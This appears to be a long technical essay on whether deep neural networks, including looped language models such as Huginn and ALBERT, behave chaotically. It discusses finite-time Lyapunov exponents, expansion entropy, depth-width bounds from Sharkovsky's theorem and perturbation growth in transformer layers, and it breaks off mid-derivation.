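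A process may also be too short to resemble its ideal version. Hunt and Ott face this problem because their measure of chaos is a limit, which they have to estimate from computer runs of finite length. They plot the logarithm of the growth against the number of steps, look for a range in which the points lie on a straight line, and take the slope of that line as their estimate. To judge how far the range extends, they repeat the calculation with more starting points, for example 100,000 instead of 1,000, and see where the results agree. For the doughnut map, the plot would keep bending because the logarithm of n grows more and more slowly. One could apply the same test to a network by plotting ln Λ after each layer, although it would be hard to establish a straight line from only 24 or 32 points.

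How many steps are enough depends on how fast differences grow and how small they are at first. If a difference starts at size δ and grows at a steady rate λ, it has the size δe^(λn) after n steps. Setting this equal to some larger size Δ and solving for n gives

n = ln(Δ/δ) / λ

For the doubling map with δ = 0.000001 and Δ = 0.5, the formula gives 18.9 steps, and the table in the first section shows the distance passing 0.5 at step 19. Liu and colleagues use "Lyapunov time" to mean the time a small disturbance takes to grow to the full size of the region in which the system moves.

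The following table gives the number of layers needed for three amounts of growth.

| Growth rate per layer | 100-fold | 10,000-fold | 1,000,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 93 | 185 | 277 |
| 0.2 | 24 | 47 | 70 |
| 0.693 (doubling) | 7 | 14 | 20 |

A depth of 24 layers is therefore short if the rate is 0.05 and long if every layer doubles the difference. It also depends on how small the differences of interest are. If inputs never differ by less than a hundredth of Δ, a 24-layer network with a rate of 0.2 has just enough layers to separate them. If they can differ by as little as a millionth of Δ, it has about a third of the layers it needs. Liu and colleagues measured BERT-mini, a small language model with four transformer layers, and found mostly positive exponents in every layer. To enlarge a difference a million times in four layers, BERT-mini would need a rate of 3.5 per layer,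 which multiplies the difference by 32 each time.

The formula also offers a way around the problem of units. A difference δ at the input reaches the size Δ by the last layer if

λL ≥ ln(Δ/δ)

Measuring the output in millimetres instead of metres increases λL by ln 1000. It also makes Δ, a distance at the output, 1,000 times as large, so the right-hand side increases by the same amount. The units therefore affect the growth rate but not whether a network can turn a given small change in its input into a given large change in its output. The formula assumes that the difference stays small enough for the derivative to describe it, which usually stops being true once the difference is as large as the region the states occupy.

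Liu and colleagues built a network to test different durations. A trained linear layer turns an image of a digit into a starting state, a fixed random layer acts on that state repeatedly, and another trained linear layer reads off the answer. The middle part is an iterated map, so it has a true Lyapunov exponent. As they raised the number of repetitions from 5 to 10 and 15, the finite-time exponents moved closer to the true one. In the chaotic range, training tended to be fastest when the number of repetitions was close to the Lyapunov time. Accuracy fell with many more repetitions, and they attribute the drop to overfitting.

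### What finite-time exponents do in fluid mechanics

Researchers who study fluid mixing have used finite-time exponents for decades. Their velocity data often cover only a limited period. *Finite-time Lagrangian transport analysis* (2009) explains that the usual definitions of attracting and repelling orbits do not apply to such data. Researchers therefore use definitions for a given time interval, under which an orbit can attract or repel its neighbours over one interval but not over a longer one. This has been useful in studies of ocean currents, because eddies and jets also form and disappear.

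Researchers often map the exponent across a body of water. For many starting points, they compute how strongly the flow pulls neighbouring particles apart over a period such as a week. The points with the largest values often form thin lines, called ridges. Water on one side of a ridge goes somewhere different from water on the other side. These ridges are one kind of Lagrangian coherent structure, a moving boundary that organises the flow.

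This shows that a finite-time exponent can be a sound scientific quantity, but it doesn't justify the word "chaotic", since a ridge marks where the flow separates, and non-chaotic flows separate too. The analogy with networks also has a weakness. A particle's position is in metres at both the start and the end, so the choice of unit cancels. *Geometrical Constraints on Finite-time Lyapunov Exponents in Two and Three Dimensions*, which deals with mixing in fluids and plasmas, mentions that defining the exponents requires first choosing a way to measure distance, usually ordinary Euclidean distance. This choice is natural for water but a convention for class scores.

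Kuehn and Wöhrer give a good argument for preferring finite-time exponents in networks. They study neural ODEs, networks whose state changes continuously according to a differential equation and whose output depends on the state at a fixed time T. If the equation does not change with time, one input can lie on the path that starts from another. The two inputs then have the same long-run behavior, but they can still belong to different classes because one is further along the path at time T. An infinite-time exponent would describe the long-run behavior, which does not affect the classification.

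Their experiments also show that the problem of units can arise in training. They trained neural ODEs to separate two crescent-shaped groups of points in a plane, with T = 10 and 100 steps. Ridges of large exponents followed the decision boundary, the line where the predicted class changes. When they retrained a model with a penalty on large exponents over the whole period, the exponents fell by about the same amount almost everywhere, but the classification hardly changed because the final linear layer compensated. Two models that behave almost identically can therefore have quite different exponents for the part before the last layer. When they penalised only the first fifth of the period, the decision boundary became wider and the model became more robust against small deliberate changes to its input.

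In neural ODEs, it can be unclear what counts as a layer. Some differential equation solvers adjust their step size as they run, so the number of steps may differ between inputs. Kuehn and Wöhrer avoid this problem by dividing by time instead of by the number of steps.

### Ridges in trained networks

Storm and colleagues had the idea of looking for such ridges in ordinary feedforward networks. They trained tanh networks of different widths and depths on 36,000 points in a plane, divided into two classes by a circle, and tested them on another 4,000. Each network classified at least 98 per cent of the points correctly. They computed the finite-time exponent for inputs across the plane, using the largest stretch from the input to the last hidden layer.

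In narrow, deep networks, large positive exponents formed a ridge along the circle. In deep networks, the direction of strongest stretching was at right angles to the ridge, as in a fluid. This makes sense because a classifier has to give clearly different outputs for a point inside the circle and a point outside it, however close together they are.

The second test used handwritten digits and a network with 16 hidden layers of 20 neurons, which was 98.88 per cent accurate. Each image has 784 pixels, so one cannot draw the ridges directly. Storm and colleagues instead added a two-neuron layer before the output, retrained only the end of the network, and plotted the images using the two neurons' values as coordinates. The ten digits formed ten clusters. The exponents were very small or negative in the middle of each cluster and much larger around the clusters.

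Images with larger exponents were also more often misclassified, and networks trained from different random starting weights disagreed more about them. As small deliberate changes turned a 9 into a 4, the exponent was small at first, rose near the decision boundary and fell again beyond it. Storm and colleagues report similar results for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

In wide networks the ridges disappeared. The exponents became nearly the same for all inputs, and for the digits their average became positive. Storm and colleagues attribute this to a different way of learning, in which a very wide network can spread the inputs over so many dimensions that a simple final layer can separate the classes without ridges. In a network with two hidden layers, they left the hidden weights random and trained only the output weights. The classification error still fell as the width increased,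 although full training gave a lower error.

A ridge can appear without chaos. The toy network from the first section (one tanh neuron per layer, with a weight of 2) sorts positive from negative numbers when it is extended from three layers to 16, because almost every positive input ends up near 0.96 and almost every negative one near −0.96. At the input 0, each layer doubles a small difference, so the exponent is ln 2, the same as for the doubling map. At the input 0.5, it is about −1.6. A plot of the exponent would have a sharp peak at 0, the boundary between the classes.

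Since the layers are identical, one can repeat them forever and apply the standard definitions. The result is not chaotic, because every starting point other than 0 settles at one of two values, and 0 stays where it is. Hunt and Ott treat this kind of case explicitly. Near an isolated repelling point, the loss of starting points that leave the neighbourhood exactly offsets the growth of small differences, so their measure of chaos is zero. Storm and colleagues describe the two classes as two basins of attraction with a ridge between them, so the ridges they found may well be of this kind.

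### When trained networks get deeper

A more careful version of the claim is that, in a family of networks with more and more layers, the growth rate approaches a positive limit. This would remove the problem of units and restore the limit that the definition requires.

The idea works well for random networks because there is a natural way to add a layer, which is to draw another set of weights from the same distribution. Poole and colleagues' claim about a chaotic phase is of this type. Li (2018), in *Analysis on the Nonlinear Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, treats the layers as a random dynamical system, in which a different map acts at each step, and calculates exponents for tanh layers with Gaussian random weights. The exponent was always negative with one neuron per layer, but with more neurons it became positive over a middle range of weight variances. Li concludes that chaotic behaviour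 exists in practical networks, since real inputs have many dimensions.

That conclusion depends on Gaussian weights being a good approximation to those of real networks. They often are before training, but measurements by Storm and colleagues suggest that they are not afterwards. On the decision boundary of the two-class task, the total logarithmic stretching λL approached a constant C as depth L increased, so the rate per layer is about C/L and goes to zero.

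This happens because the network has to produce outputs that differ by about 1 for inputs on opposite sides of the boundary, and the closest such inputs are about as far apart as neighbouring training points. In the notation used above, Δ is about 1 and δ is the typical distance between neighbours, so training makes λL about equal to ln(Δ/δ). If the 36,000 training points were spread evenly over a square with sides of length 1, neighbours would be about 0.005 apart, and the network would need to stretch differences about 190-fold. λ would then be about 0.52 per layer in a network with 10 layers and 0.05 in one with 100. In their 2023 preprint, Storm and colleagues add that λL is larger when the points are more densely packed, as this explanation predicts.

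The total stretching required of the trained network is fixed, so a deeper network stretches less per layer. At any depth, the network therefore has roughly the number of layers that the formula for n requires. In a chaotic system, by contrast, the rate of stretching is fixed, so a longer run produces more stretching in total.

In the centre of the input plane, well away from the boundary, Storm and colleagues found that the total follows a different rule for sufficiently deep networks:

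λL ≈ −cL + ln N

where N is the number of neurons per layer and c is a positive constant. The width adds the same amount at every depth, much as a change of units would. If the width stays the same and the depth increases, the rate approaches −c. A family of ever deeper networks trained on this task would therefore have a limiting exponent of zero on the boundary and a negative one in the centre, and neither counts as chaos. The evidence comes from one simple task and one type of network. Still, it is the most direct test of the growing-depth version of the claim, and the claim fails it.

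In these experiments, the ridge disappears when the network is wide enough for the background to reach the ridge's level, and this width grows exponentially with depth. Keeping the exponents positive everywhere would require making the network exponentially wider as it gets deeper.

In their June 2023 preprint, Storm and colleagues wrote that the multiplicative ergodic theorem guarantees that the finite-time exponent converges to the same value for every input as the number of layers goes to infinity. The theorem, due to Valery Oseledets, concerns long products of matrices, such as the product of Jacobians in the chain rule. It requires the sequence of matrices to be stationary, meaning that its statistics are the same at every point. For the limit to be the same for every input, the process must also be ergodic, so that one long run is representative of all the others.

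Independent random layers can meet these conditions, but trained layers may not, because early and late layers may serve different functions. Without stationarity, the average growth rate may not converge as depth increases. Suppose that the first layer doubles every difference, the next 9 halve it, the next 90 double it, the next 900 halve it, and so on. The average growth rate is −0.55 after 10 layers, +0.57 after 100 and −0.57 after 1,000, and it continues to swing between about −0.57 and +0.57.

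Another difficulty is that the theorem does not relate the exponents of networks trained separately at different depths. It concerns longer and longer parts of a single infinite sequence. If one trains a 20-layer network and then a 40-layer network, the first 20 layers of the second are not the layers of the first, so the two exponents come from different sequences.

The more careful version published in February 2024 applies the theorem only to the initial random weights and states that training makes the exponent depend on the input, even for very deep networks. That agrees with the measurements, in which the boundary and the centre have different limits.

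### Transient chaos

Poole and colleagues use the term "transient chaos" for their finite networks, but it has a more specific meaning in dynamical systems theory. There it refers to irregular motion near a chaotic set that does not attract its surroundings. An orbit that starts close to this set moves chaotically for a while, possibly a long time, then escapes and settles into simpler motion.

Hunt and Ott describe a one-dimensional map that stretches the interval from 0 to 1/3 threefold and the interval from 1/2 to 1 twofold, flipping the second, so that each covers the whole range from 0 to 1. Points in the gap between 1/3 and 1/2 leave this range, and almost all of them end up at a fixed point at −1/2. The gap takes up a sixth of the range, and each step removes a sixth of the points that remain. After 10 steps 16 per cent are left, after 20 steps 2.6 per cent, and after 50 steps about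 one in 9,000.

A few points never fall into the gap. They form an infinite set full of holes, called a chaotic repeller, on which the map is chaotic in the ordinary sense, over unlimited time. Orbits that start very close to the repeller take the longest to escape. Until they do, small differences between them grow at an average rate of about 0.86 per step. After escaping, these orbits converge, so their true Lyapunov exponents are negative. The chaos therefore can't be detected from the long-run exponents of typical orbits alone.

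Hunt and Ott's measure detects transient chaos by comparing the rate at which small differences grow with the rate at which orbits leave the region. For an isolated repelling point, such as 0 in the toy classifier, the two rates cancel. For this map, growth is faster than loss, and the measure equals ln 2. The chaotic set is permanent, though a typical orbit behaves chaotically only for a time. Both rates are limits, so even transient chaos is defined over unlimited time.

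In transient chaos, the time of escape differs from one starting point to the next and follows from the rule itself. Stopping a process early does not produce such escapes. If one runs the doubling map for only 20 steps, no orbit has escaped. Likewise, the activity of a random network in its chaotic phase would stay irregular if there were more layers, and it ends after the same layer for every input because the network has no more layers. "Truncated chaos" would be a more accurate name than "transient chaos" for what Poole and colleagues describe.

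A network could show transient chaos in the technical sense, but a finite depth and a positive exponent are not enough to establish it. One would also have to specify how the layers continue, find a set of states that never settle, and show that inputs take longer to settle the closer they are to this set. A decision boundary is the natural place to look for such a set because, according to Hunt and Ott, chaotic repellers are central to the study of fractal basin boundaries, which separate two outcomes and are intricate at every scale. The boundary in the two-class task of Storm and colleagues is a smooth circle, which gives no reason to expect such a set there.

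## Does it matter whether the layers are different or repeated?

Each layer of an ordinary network has its own weights, so a forward pass never applies the same rule twice. A changing rule can still produce chaos, but Devaney's definition of chaos does not fit such a process because it concerns a single map. Its condition on periodic orbits, for example, assumes that a state returning to an earlier value will repeat the same cycle, which fails if a different layer acts on it the second time.

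Suppose each layer takes a number between 0 and 1, either doubles or triples it, and keeps only the part after the decimal point. A coin toss decides whether each layer doubles or triples, and the sequence of layers is then fixed. As in the doubling map, each layer stretches small differences, and dropping the whole part keeps the result between 0 and 1. In a long sequence, about half the layers double and half triple, so small differences grow at an average exponential rate of (ln 2 + ln 3)/2, or about 0.90 per layer. The reasons for calling the doubling map chaotic therefore apply to this process too.

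### Expansion entropy

Hunt and Ott wanted a definition that also covers systems under irregular outside influence, such as a fluid whose currents keep changing. They call their measure expansion entropy. To apply it to layers, let Fₙ stand for the first n layers together, and choose a bounded region S of the state space. Sₙ is the set of starting states whose orbits stay in S for all n layers. At each state, the Jacobian of Fₙ stretches small differences in some directions and shrinks them in others. G is the product of all the stretch factors greater than 1, so a Jacobian with factors 3, 2 and 0.5 has G = 6. With μ for volume, the definition is

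Eₙ = (1/μ(S)) · ∫ G(DFₙ(x)) dμ(x), with the integral taken over Sₙ

H₀ = lim (n → ∞) (1/n) · ln Eₙ

The system is chaotic on S if H₀ is positive.

Stretching increases the integral, and escape from S reduces it. For x → 2x on the whole number line, with S the interval from 0 to 1, only points that start between 0 and 2⁻ⁿ are still in S after n steps. Each has G = 2ⁿ, so Eₙ = 2⁻ⁿ × 2ⁿ = 1 and H₀ is zero. In the doubling map no points escape, so Eₙ is 2ⁿ and H₀ is ln 2. In the coin-toss example H₀ is about 0.90.

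Weights that vary irregularly from layer to layer are not enough for chaos under this definition. Hunt and Ott ask whether a system responds chaotically to one given sequence of influences, regular or irregular. If each layer rotates the state by a different random angle, the state changes irregularly, but the distances between states stay the same, so G is always 1 and H₀ is zero.

The definition requires all the maps to act on the same state space. An image classifier that goes from 784 pixels to 20 neurons does not meet this requirement, but the residual stream of a transformer does, as long as the text length is fixed. The definition also requires infinitely many maps.

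Random layers do provide an endless sequence, and the multiplicative ergodic theorem then guarantees, under the conditions given in the previous section, that the growth rate approaches a limit. In the coin-toss example this is simply the law of large numbers, since the logarithms of the factors add up. Matrices are harder because a layer's effect depends on direction, but one case is easy. If the layers are linear, with N neurons and independent Gaussian weights of variance σ²/N, no direction is special. Each layer multiplies the length of any vector by a random factor from the same distribution, and the law of large numbers applies again. The largest exponent is about ln σ − 1/(2N), which is 0.090 for σ = 1.1 and N = 100. Almost every sequence of such layers has this exponent. (Linear layers never bring states back, so this network has a positive exponent without being chaotic.)

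### Which layer comes next?

Anyone who extends a trained network has to invent the next layer. Suppose a network has 32 layers, each of which multiplies a number between 0 and 1 by 1.1 and keeps the part after the decimal point. Small differences grow 21-fold over the network, at a rate of ln 1.1, or 0.095, per layer. The following table shows what happens to this rate under four ways of adding layers.

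| Layers after the 32nd | Average rate after 320 layers | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the number unchanged | 0.010 | 0 |
| Repeat the block of 32 | 0.095 | 0.095 |
| Divide by 1.1 | −0.076 | −0.095 |
| Double, and drop the whole part | 0.633 | 0.693 |

Repeating the block or adding doubling layers makes the process chaotic, whereas the other two continuations do not.

A transformer's whole stack of layers can be repeated, because the residual stream has the same width at both ends. But Jones notes that the stream grows from block to block, so the last layer's output is typically larger than the inputs on which the first layer trained. One could compute an exponent for the repeated stack, but it would describe a new system that nobody trained or uses.

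### Random weights, shared or not

In wide random networks, many results are the same whether the weights change from layer to layer or repeat. Helias and colleagues use one framework for deep networks, which have new weights in each layer, and recurrent networks, which reuse the same weights. They follow a joint derivation by Segadlo and colleagues. With independent Gaussian weights, the mean-field equations for the length q and the correlation c are the same for both.

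In a wide recurrent network, the reused weight matrix acts much like a new one at each step, even though the network's state already depends on it. After ten steps, the network has applied the matrix to only ten vectors per input. In a network with 1,000 neurons, these span ten of 1,000 dimensions, and the matrix is as unpredictable as a new one in the remaining directions. Where the next vector overlaps with earlier ones, its average squared length after multiplication is still the same as with a new matrix. The argument requires the number of steps to stay fixed while the width goes to infinity. It fails for symmetric weights, where the connection from neuron i to neuron j equals the one from j to i, because a signal then partly returns to where it came from.

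The two kinds of network differ in how states at different steps relate to each other. In a recurrent network with fixed biases, a state and its successor can be treated as two inputs to the same network, so their correlation follows the same map as that of any other pair of inputs. In the ordered phase this correlation approaches 1, and the network settles at a fixed point. If every layer has new weights and biases, successive states are uncorrelated and the state never settles. In the ordered phase, though, different inputs still converge to the same path, as they do in the recurrent network.

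The boundary between the phases, χ₁ = 1, is the same whether the layers are different or repeated. Above it, a very wide recurrent network with tanh neurons is chaotic in the ordinary sense, and a network with different weights in each layer has the same statistics at each layer as the recurrent network has at each step. Poole and colleagues' use of "chaotic" for untrained networks therefore rests on more than analogy, but this equivalence doesn't carry over to trained networks.

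### The tent map as a network

If all layers share their weights, the network is literally an iterated map, and the next layer is no longer a matter of choice. A small network of this kind can be chaotic. Telgarsky (2015), in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*, builds the tent map from two ReLU units:

t(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½)

On the interval from 0 to 1, t rises from 0 at the left end to 1 at the midpoint, then falls back to 0 at the right end. Like the doubling map, it stretches the interval to twice its length, but it folds the interval instead of cutting it. The slope is 2 or −2 everywhere except at the peak, so the Lyapunov exponent is ln 2. Telgarsky applies a third ReLU unit to the output, which makes it zero for inputs outside the interval.

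Applying t twice gives a graph with two teeth, because t(x) crosses the whole interval once as it rises and once as it falls. Each further application doubles the number of teeth, so k applications give 2^(k−1). Ten applications give 512 teeth, made of 1,024 straight pieces, each 1,024 times as steep as the line y = x.

A shallow network has difficulty reproducing this graph, which can be proved by counting straight pieces. Adding a function with a pieces to one with b pieces gives at most a + b pieces, but applying one to the output of the other can give as many as a·b. A ReLU network with l layers of m units therefore has at most (2m)^l pieces, a limit that grows much faster with depth than with width.

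Telgarsky constructs a classification problem with 2^k evenly spaced points whose labels alternate between 0 and 1. A network with 2k layers of two units each, which repeats the tent map k times, classifies every point correctly. A network with l layers and at most 2^((k−3)/l − 1) units per layer misclassifies at least a sixth of the points. For k = 43, the deep network has 86 layers and 172 units in total, while a two-layer network with 524,288 units per layer still misclassifies at least a sixth of the points.

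### From cycles to bounds on width

Repetition alone does not explain why the tent map is difficult for shallow networks. If the slope is 1 instead of 2, the same architecture gives a map that rises to ½ and falls again. This map leaves every number from 0 to ½ unchanged, so applying it again has no effect, and the graph still has only one tooth after a thousand applications.

Chatziafratis, Panageas and colleagues (2019), in *Depth-Width Trade-offs for ReLU Networks via Sharkovsky's Theorem*, trace the difference to the map's cycles. The tent map with slope 2 has a cycle of length 3, which runs from 2/9 to 4/9 to 8/9 and back to 2/9. A theorem that Oleksandr Sharkovsky published in 1964 arranges the possible lengths of cycles in this order:

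3, 5, 7, … , 2·3, 2·5, 2·7, … , 4·3, 4·5, … , 8, 4, 2, 1

If a continuous map of an interval has a cycle of one length, it also has cycles of every length that comes later in Sharkovskii's ordering, which begins with 3. A map with a cycle of length 3 therefore has cycles of all lengths. Li and Yorke proved this special case again in their 1975 paper.

The cycle 2/9, 4/9, 8/9 marks off two intervals. The tent map takes the left interval, from 2/9 to 4/9, onto the right one, from 4/9 to 8/9, and takes the right interval across both. Each time the graph of tᵏ crosses the right interval, the graph of the next iterate crosses both intervals, and each crossing of the left interval produces another crossing of the right one. The minimum number of crossings of the right interval therefore follows the Fibonacci numbers 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on, which grow by a factor that approaches the golden ratio,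 about 1.618. The tent map's actual number of crossings doubles at each step, but this argument works for any continuous map with a cycle of length 3.

In the general theorem, f has a cycle of length m·p, where m is a power of two (possibly 1) and p is an odd number greater than 1. The growth factor ρ is the root above 1 of

λ^(p−1) − λ^(p−2) − 1 = 0

For every k, there is a set of labelled points that mk applications of f classify without error. Any ReLU network with l layers and at most ρ^(k/l)/8 units per layer misclassifies at least a quarter of these points.

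How quickly oscillations increase when a map is repeated depends on the order in which a cycle visits its points, as well as on the cycle's length. Sanford and Chatziafratis (2021), in *Expressivity of Neural Networks via Chaotic Itineraries beyond Sharkovsky's Theorem*, compare two maps that both have a single peak and a cycle through 1/5, 2/5, 3/5 and 4/5. One visits the points in increasing order before returning to 1/5, while the other goes from 1/5 to 3/5, then 2/5, 4/5 and back. With the increasing order, the number of oscillations in the k-th iterate grows at least as fast as 1.839ᵏ. If a map has the other order and no cycle of length 8, the number grows no faster than k³, and a two-layer network of moderate size can approximate the k-th iterate.

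Their theorem applies to maps that are symmetric and concave, with a single peak and an increasing cycle of length p. Here ρ is the largest root of

λ^p − 2λ^(p−1) + 1 = 0

The value of ρ is 1.618 for p = 3, 1.839 for p = 4 and 1.928 for p = 5, and it approaches 2 for long cycles. A ReLU network with l layers and at most ρ^(k/l)/8 units per layer must differ from the k-th iterate somewhere by at least a constant that is the same for all such maps and all k.

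The conditions on the shape of the map are necessary because many oscillations may be too small to matter. Sanford and Chatziafratis construct a map that has a cycle of length 3 and whose iterates have exponentially many oscillations, each at most 0.1 high. A two-layer network of constant width approximates each iterate to within 0.1.

They also show that the growth changes abruptly at the boundary of chaos. If a map with one peak has a cycle whose length is not a power of two, the number of oscillations grows exponentially and the topological entropy, a standard measure of how complicated a map's orbits are, is positive. For symmetric maps in the period-doubling regime, where the longest cycle is a standard cycle of length 2, 4, 8 and so on, the growth is only polynomial and the entropy is zero. Under suitable smoothness conditions, topological entropy equals Hunt and Ott's expansion entropy,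 so this boundary matches their definition of chaos.

These bounds are rigorous consequences of chaos at finite depth, because they hold for every k even though positive entropy describes infinitely many repetitions. For example, a network that repeats a chaotic map ten times computes a function that a much shallower network can match only with many more units.

A complicated function at depth 32 does not show that the layers came from a chaotic map, since 32 unrelated layers can also produce many straight pieces. An extremely small change in the weights can determine whether a map has a cycle of length 3. Chatziafratis and colleagues give the example of a tent map whose slope is exactly the golden ratio, which has such a cycle but loses it if the slope is reduced at all.

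It is also unclear how often real tasks need such functions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that Telgarsky's result doesn't show that practical tasks have this structure or that training would find the compact deep solution. Chatziafratis and colleagues trained small networks on 8,000 points whose labels changed every 1,000 points. With six units per layer, accuracy generally improved with depth and reached 99.04 per cent at five hidden layers. But Chatziafratis and colleagues know of no way to find the relevant cycles in an ordinary prediction task.

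### A trained network that becomes chaotic when repeated

Training can produce a chaotic map if the data come from one. In *Neural Networks as Geometric Chaotic Maps*, Li and Ravela (2019) trained a network with one hidden layer of four tanh neurons on Lorenz's three-variable equations. They used only 40 examples, each pairing a state with the state 0.01 time units later. They then fed the network's output back as its next input 2,000 times. The orbit traced both wings of the Lorenz attractor, the butterfly-shaped set around which the true solutions move.

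They also compared finite-time Lyapunov exponents from 2,000 pairs of starting points. Over 5 and 50 steps, the network's exponents closely matched those of the equations. Over 500 steps, both sets clustered around the known long-term value of about 0.91 per unit of time.

At that rate, one pass through the network enlarges a typical small difference by slightly less than 1 per cent, and it takes about 76 passes to double it. Growth this small in a single pass would not suggest chaos. Li and Ravela attribute the chaos to the combination of steps within a pass. The combined weight matrix stretches by factors of about 2.8 and 1.2 in two directions, and the tanh neurons squeeze the result back into a limited range. The network itself is feedforward, and an external loop turns it into a chaotic system.

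### ALBERT beyond its last layer

Some language models apply the same layer repeatedly within a forward pass. Despite its title, *Transient Chaos in BERT* (Inoue, Ohara and colleagues, 2021) studied one of these, ALBERT, a smaller relative of the language model BERT. The choice of model matters because BERT has different weights in each layer, whereas ALBERT applies one layer 12 or 24 times, depending on its size. A 25th layer would therefore be the same layer applied again, and Inoue and colleagues continued for 500 steps and more.

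Inoue and colleagues compared the trained model with five randomly initialised copies. In all of them, the vectors for all the tokens in a sentence eventually became the same, though this took much longer in the trained model. Across 1,000 sentences of 32 tokens each, the trained model's local Lyapunov exponent, which measures how fast small differences grow around a given step, was small and positive during the first 100 steps. In the longer runs, they found transient chaos, which lasted significantly longer in the trained model.

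The case for chaos is stronger for ALBERT than for an ordinary network, because ALBERT has a real iterated map and the irregular motion ends by itself. But ALBERT normally stops after 12 or 24 steps, and much of the reported behaviour comes later. The shared weights define those later steps, but training never included them. The short-term behaviour also depended on the text, and some sentences from another dataset showed the opposite pattern.

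Inoue and colleagues argue that chaos helps the model because a system that settles at a fixed point or in a cycle loses the differences between its inputs. This is true if all inputs lead to the same attractor, but a system with several attractors can keep some of those differences. A model that stops after 24 steps can also keep its inputs apart by settling slowly.

### Recurrent-depth models

Newer models repeat a block on purpose and often for a variable number of steps. The best-known example is Huginn, a language model with 3.5 billion parameters that Geiping and colleagues published in 2025. It normally applies its shared block 32 times before it predicts the next token. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) writes such a model as

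zʳ⁺¹ = F(zʳ; x)

where x is the text, which stays the same, and zʳ is the internal state after r repetitions. Each text therefore gives its own iterated map. A fixed point is a state that F leaves unchanged for that text.

Several studies from 2026 found that Huginn approaches a fixed point. *BeNice! Closing Looping's Inference-Memory Gap via KV-Sharing* (2026) measured the relative change of the state on 1,000 sequences of 2,048 tokens and found that it decreased as the layers were repeated. Four models from the Parcae family of looped models, with 140 million to 1.3 billion parameters, behaved the same way, though the largest converged more slowly. *Where KV-Cache Error Lives in Looped Language Models* (2026) found that the relative change of Huginn's keys, the vectors that attention uses to find relevant positions, fell from 54 per cent to 1.4 per cent. According to *Towards Looped Models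 Done Right, Part II*, later tokens in a text can settle before earlier ones.

Small steps alone do not prove convergence. Steps of length 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on shrink towards zero, but their total length is unlimited. *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (2026) cites studies of looped models that found cycles, slow drifts and motion that continued after the steps had become small.

A more direct test is to disturb the state and see whether the disturbance grows. In *Beyond Depth Truncation* (2026), each repetition multiplied added noise by 0.892 in Huginn and by 1.069 in Sona, another recurrent model. If these ratios held throughout, noise would shrink to about 3 per cent of its size over Huginn's 32 repetitions and grow 1.7-fold over Sona's eight. The Huginn result fits the finding that halving the number of repetitions hardly affects its predictions. Sona's weak growth over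 eight repetitions is not evidence of chaos. These ratios also average over directions, so noise could still grow in a few directions even when the ratio is below 1.

Jones looked for chaos in Huginn and found convergence and an oscillatory instability, but no chaos. In an oscillatory instability, a small deviation from a fixed point grows as it rotates around that point. If something limits the growth, the state may end up circling the fixed point indefinitely. On such a loop, the distance between neighbouring states typically neither grows nor shrinks on average, so the largest Lyapunov exponent is zero. The search can miss chaos for inputs or settings it does not cover. Still, the result agrees with the other measurements on Huginn, and Jones did find chaos in language models that read their own continuous output.

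Tomihari and Karakida, among others, have also used fixed points and Jacobians to study repeated self-attention blocks, and Luo and Yu have done so for depth-recurrent language models. In a 2026 preprint on small looped transformers, Kim found that models with the same architecture, training objective and performance can behave differently under repetition. *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* reports that some of Kim's models kept moving within a bounded region because pairs of complex eigenvalues of the Jacobian produced rotation. Jones describes Kim's finding that the model's derivatives predicted how long orbits linger where a fixed point has just vanished. Bounded motion that never settles can be chaotic or a regular rotation, so establishing chaos also requires a positive Lyapunov exponent.

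Shared weights make chaos possible without making it likely, and training affects which behaviour appears. *Think Shallow, Solve Deep* (2026) computed the eight largest finite-time Lyapunov exponents of repeated blocks and tested which parts of a training method made the blocks converge to correct answers. One part rewards the model for making its answer a fixed point, and another feeds the input into the loop more strongly. Without the stronger input, the block learned to leave its state unchanged and solved no problems. A version without the method's structural component contracted more strongly than any other and also solved none, so a model can converge reliably without reaching a correct answer.

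It is less clear why Huginn converges. *Beyond Depth Truncation* found that training with varying numbers of repetitions did not make other models contract, so this training may not fully explain why the models in the *BeNice!* measurements settle, although all of them were trained this way.

A model that settles at a fixed point can still be sensitive to its input. In the one-number loop z → 0.892z + x, a difference in the starting value of z shrinks at each repetition by the same ratio as the noise in Huginn. The fixed point is x/0.108 wherever z starts, so a change of 0.01 in x moves it by about 0.09. In a language model, x corresponds to the input text, so convergence over repetitions does not show that two similar texts will lead to similar outputs.

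## What do trained transformers do to small differences from layer to layer?

Jaca and colleagues studied ordinary language models, which do not repeat their layers, by changing the input slightly and measuring the size of the difference after each layer. They did this in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a reasoning model with 28 layers and a residual stream of 1,536 numbers per token. They found qualitatively the same results in Phi-4-mini-instruct, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters.

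### What each part of a layer does

The attention and feed-forward blocks of each layer receive a normalised copy of the residual stream and add their output back to the stream. Jaca and colleagues calculated the Jacobian of each block separately and measured its size in two ways. The spectral norm is the largest factor by which a block can stretch a small difference. The average expansion is the factor by which it multiplies the squared length of a difference, averaged over all directions. A block that stretches one direction tenfold and shrinks the other 1,535 to zero has a spectral norm of 10 but an average expansion of only 0.065.

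The feed-forward block computes two lists of numbers from a token's vector, passes one through a smooth function, and multiplies the two lists entry by entry. A change in one list therefore has more effect when the numbers in the other are large. The block's norm was above 1 in every layer, and its average expansion was above 1 in all but the first few. Both rose towards the end of the network, along with the activations. A mean-field formula that uses only the sizes of the weight matrices and the average activations came close to the measured expansion in almost every layer.

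Attention gives each position a weighted average of vectors from that position and earlier ones. A small change in the input alters both the vectors and the weights. The weights come from the softmax function, whose Jacobian never has a norm above ½, but the matrices around it can make the total effect much larger. The norm of the attention Jacobian for all positions together was above 1 in every layer and grew roughly as the square root of the number of tokens.

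Copying alone can produce such growth. If 100 positions copy their vector from the same earlier token, a change of size 1 in that token's vector appears 100 times. The combined change has length √100 = 10, though no single position has changed by more than 1. A norm above 1 for the whole text therefore doesn't show that any one vector has become more sensitive.

Normalisation divides a vector by its root mean square, S, which removes the part of a small difference that points along the vector and divides the rest by S. For the vector (3, 4), S is about 3.54, so a difference along (3, 4) disappears and one at right angles to it shrinks to 28 per cent of its size. Jaca and colleagues describe normalisation as the step that counteracts the expansion. This is correct when S is above 1, but when S is below 1, normalisation enlarges the remaining differences.

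Because of the residual connection, a difference δ becomes δ + Jδ, where J is the Jacobian of the block together with its normalisation. The squared length is then

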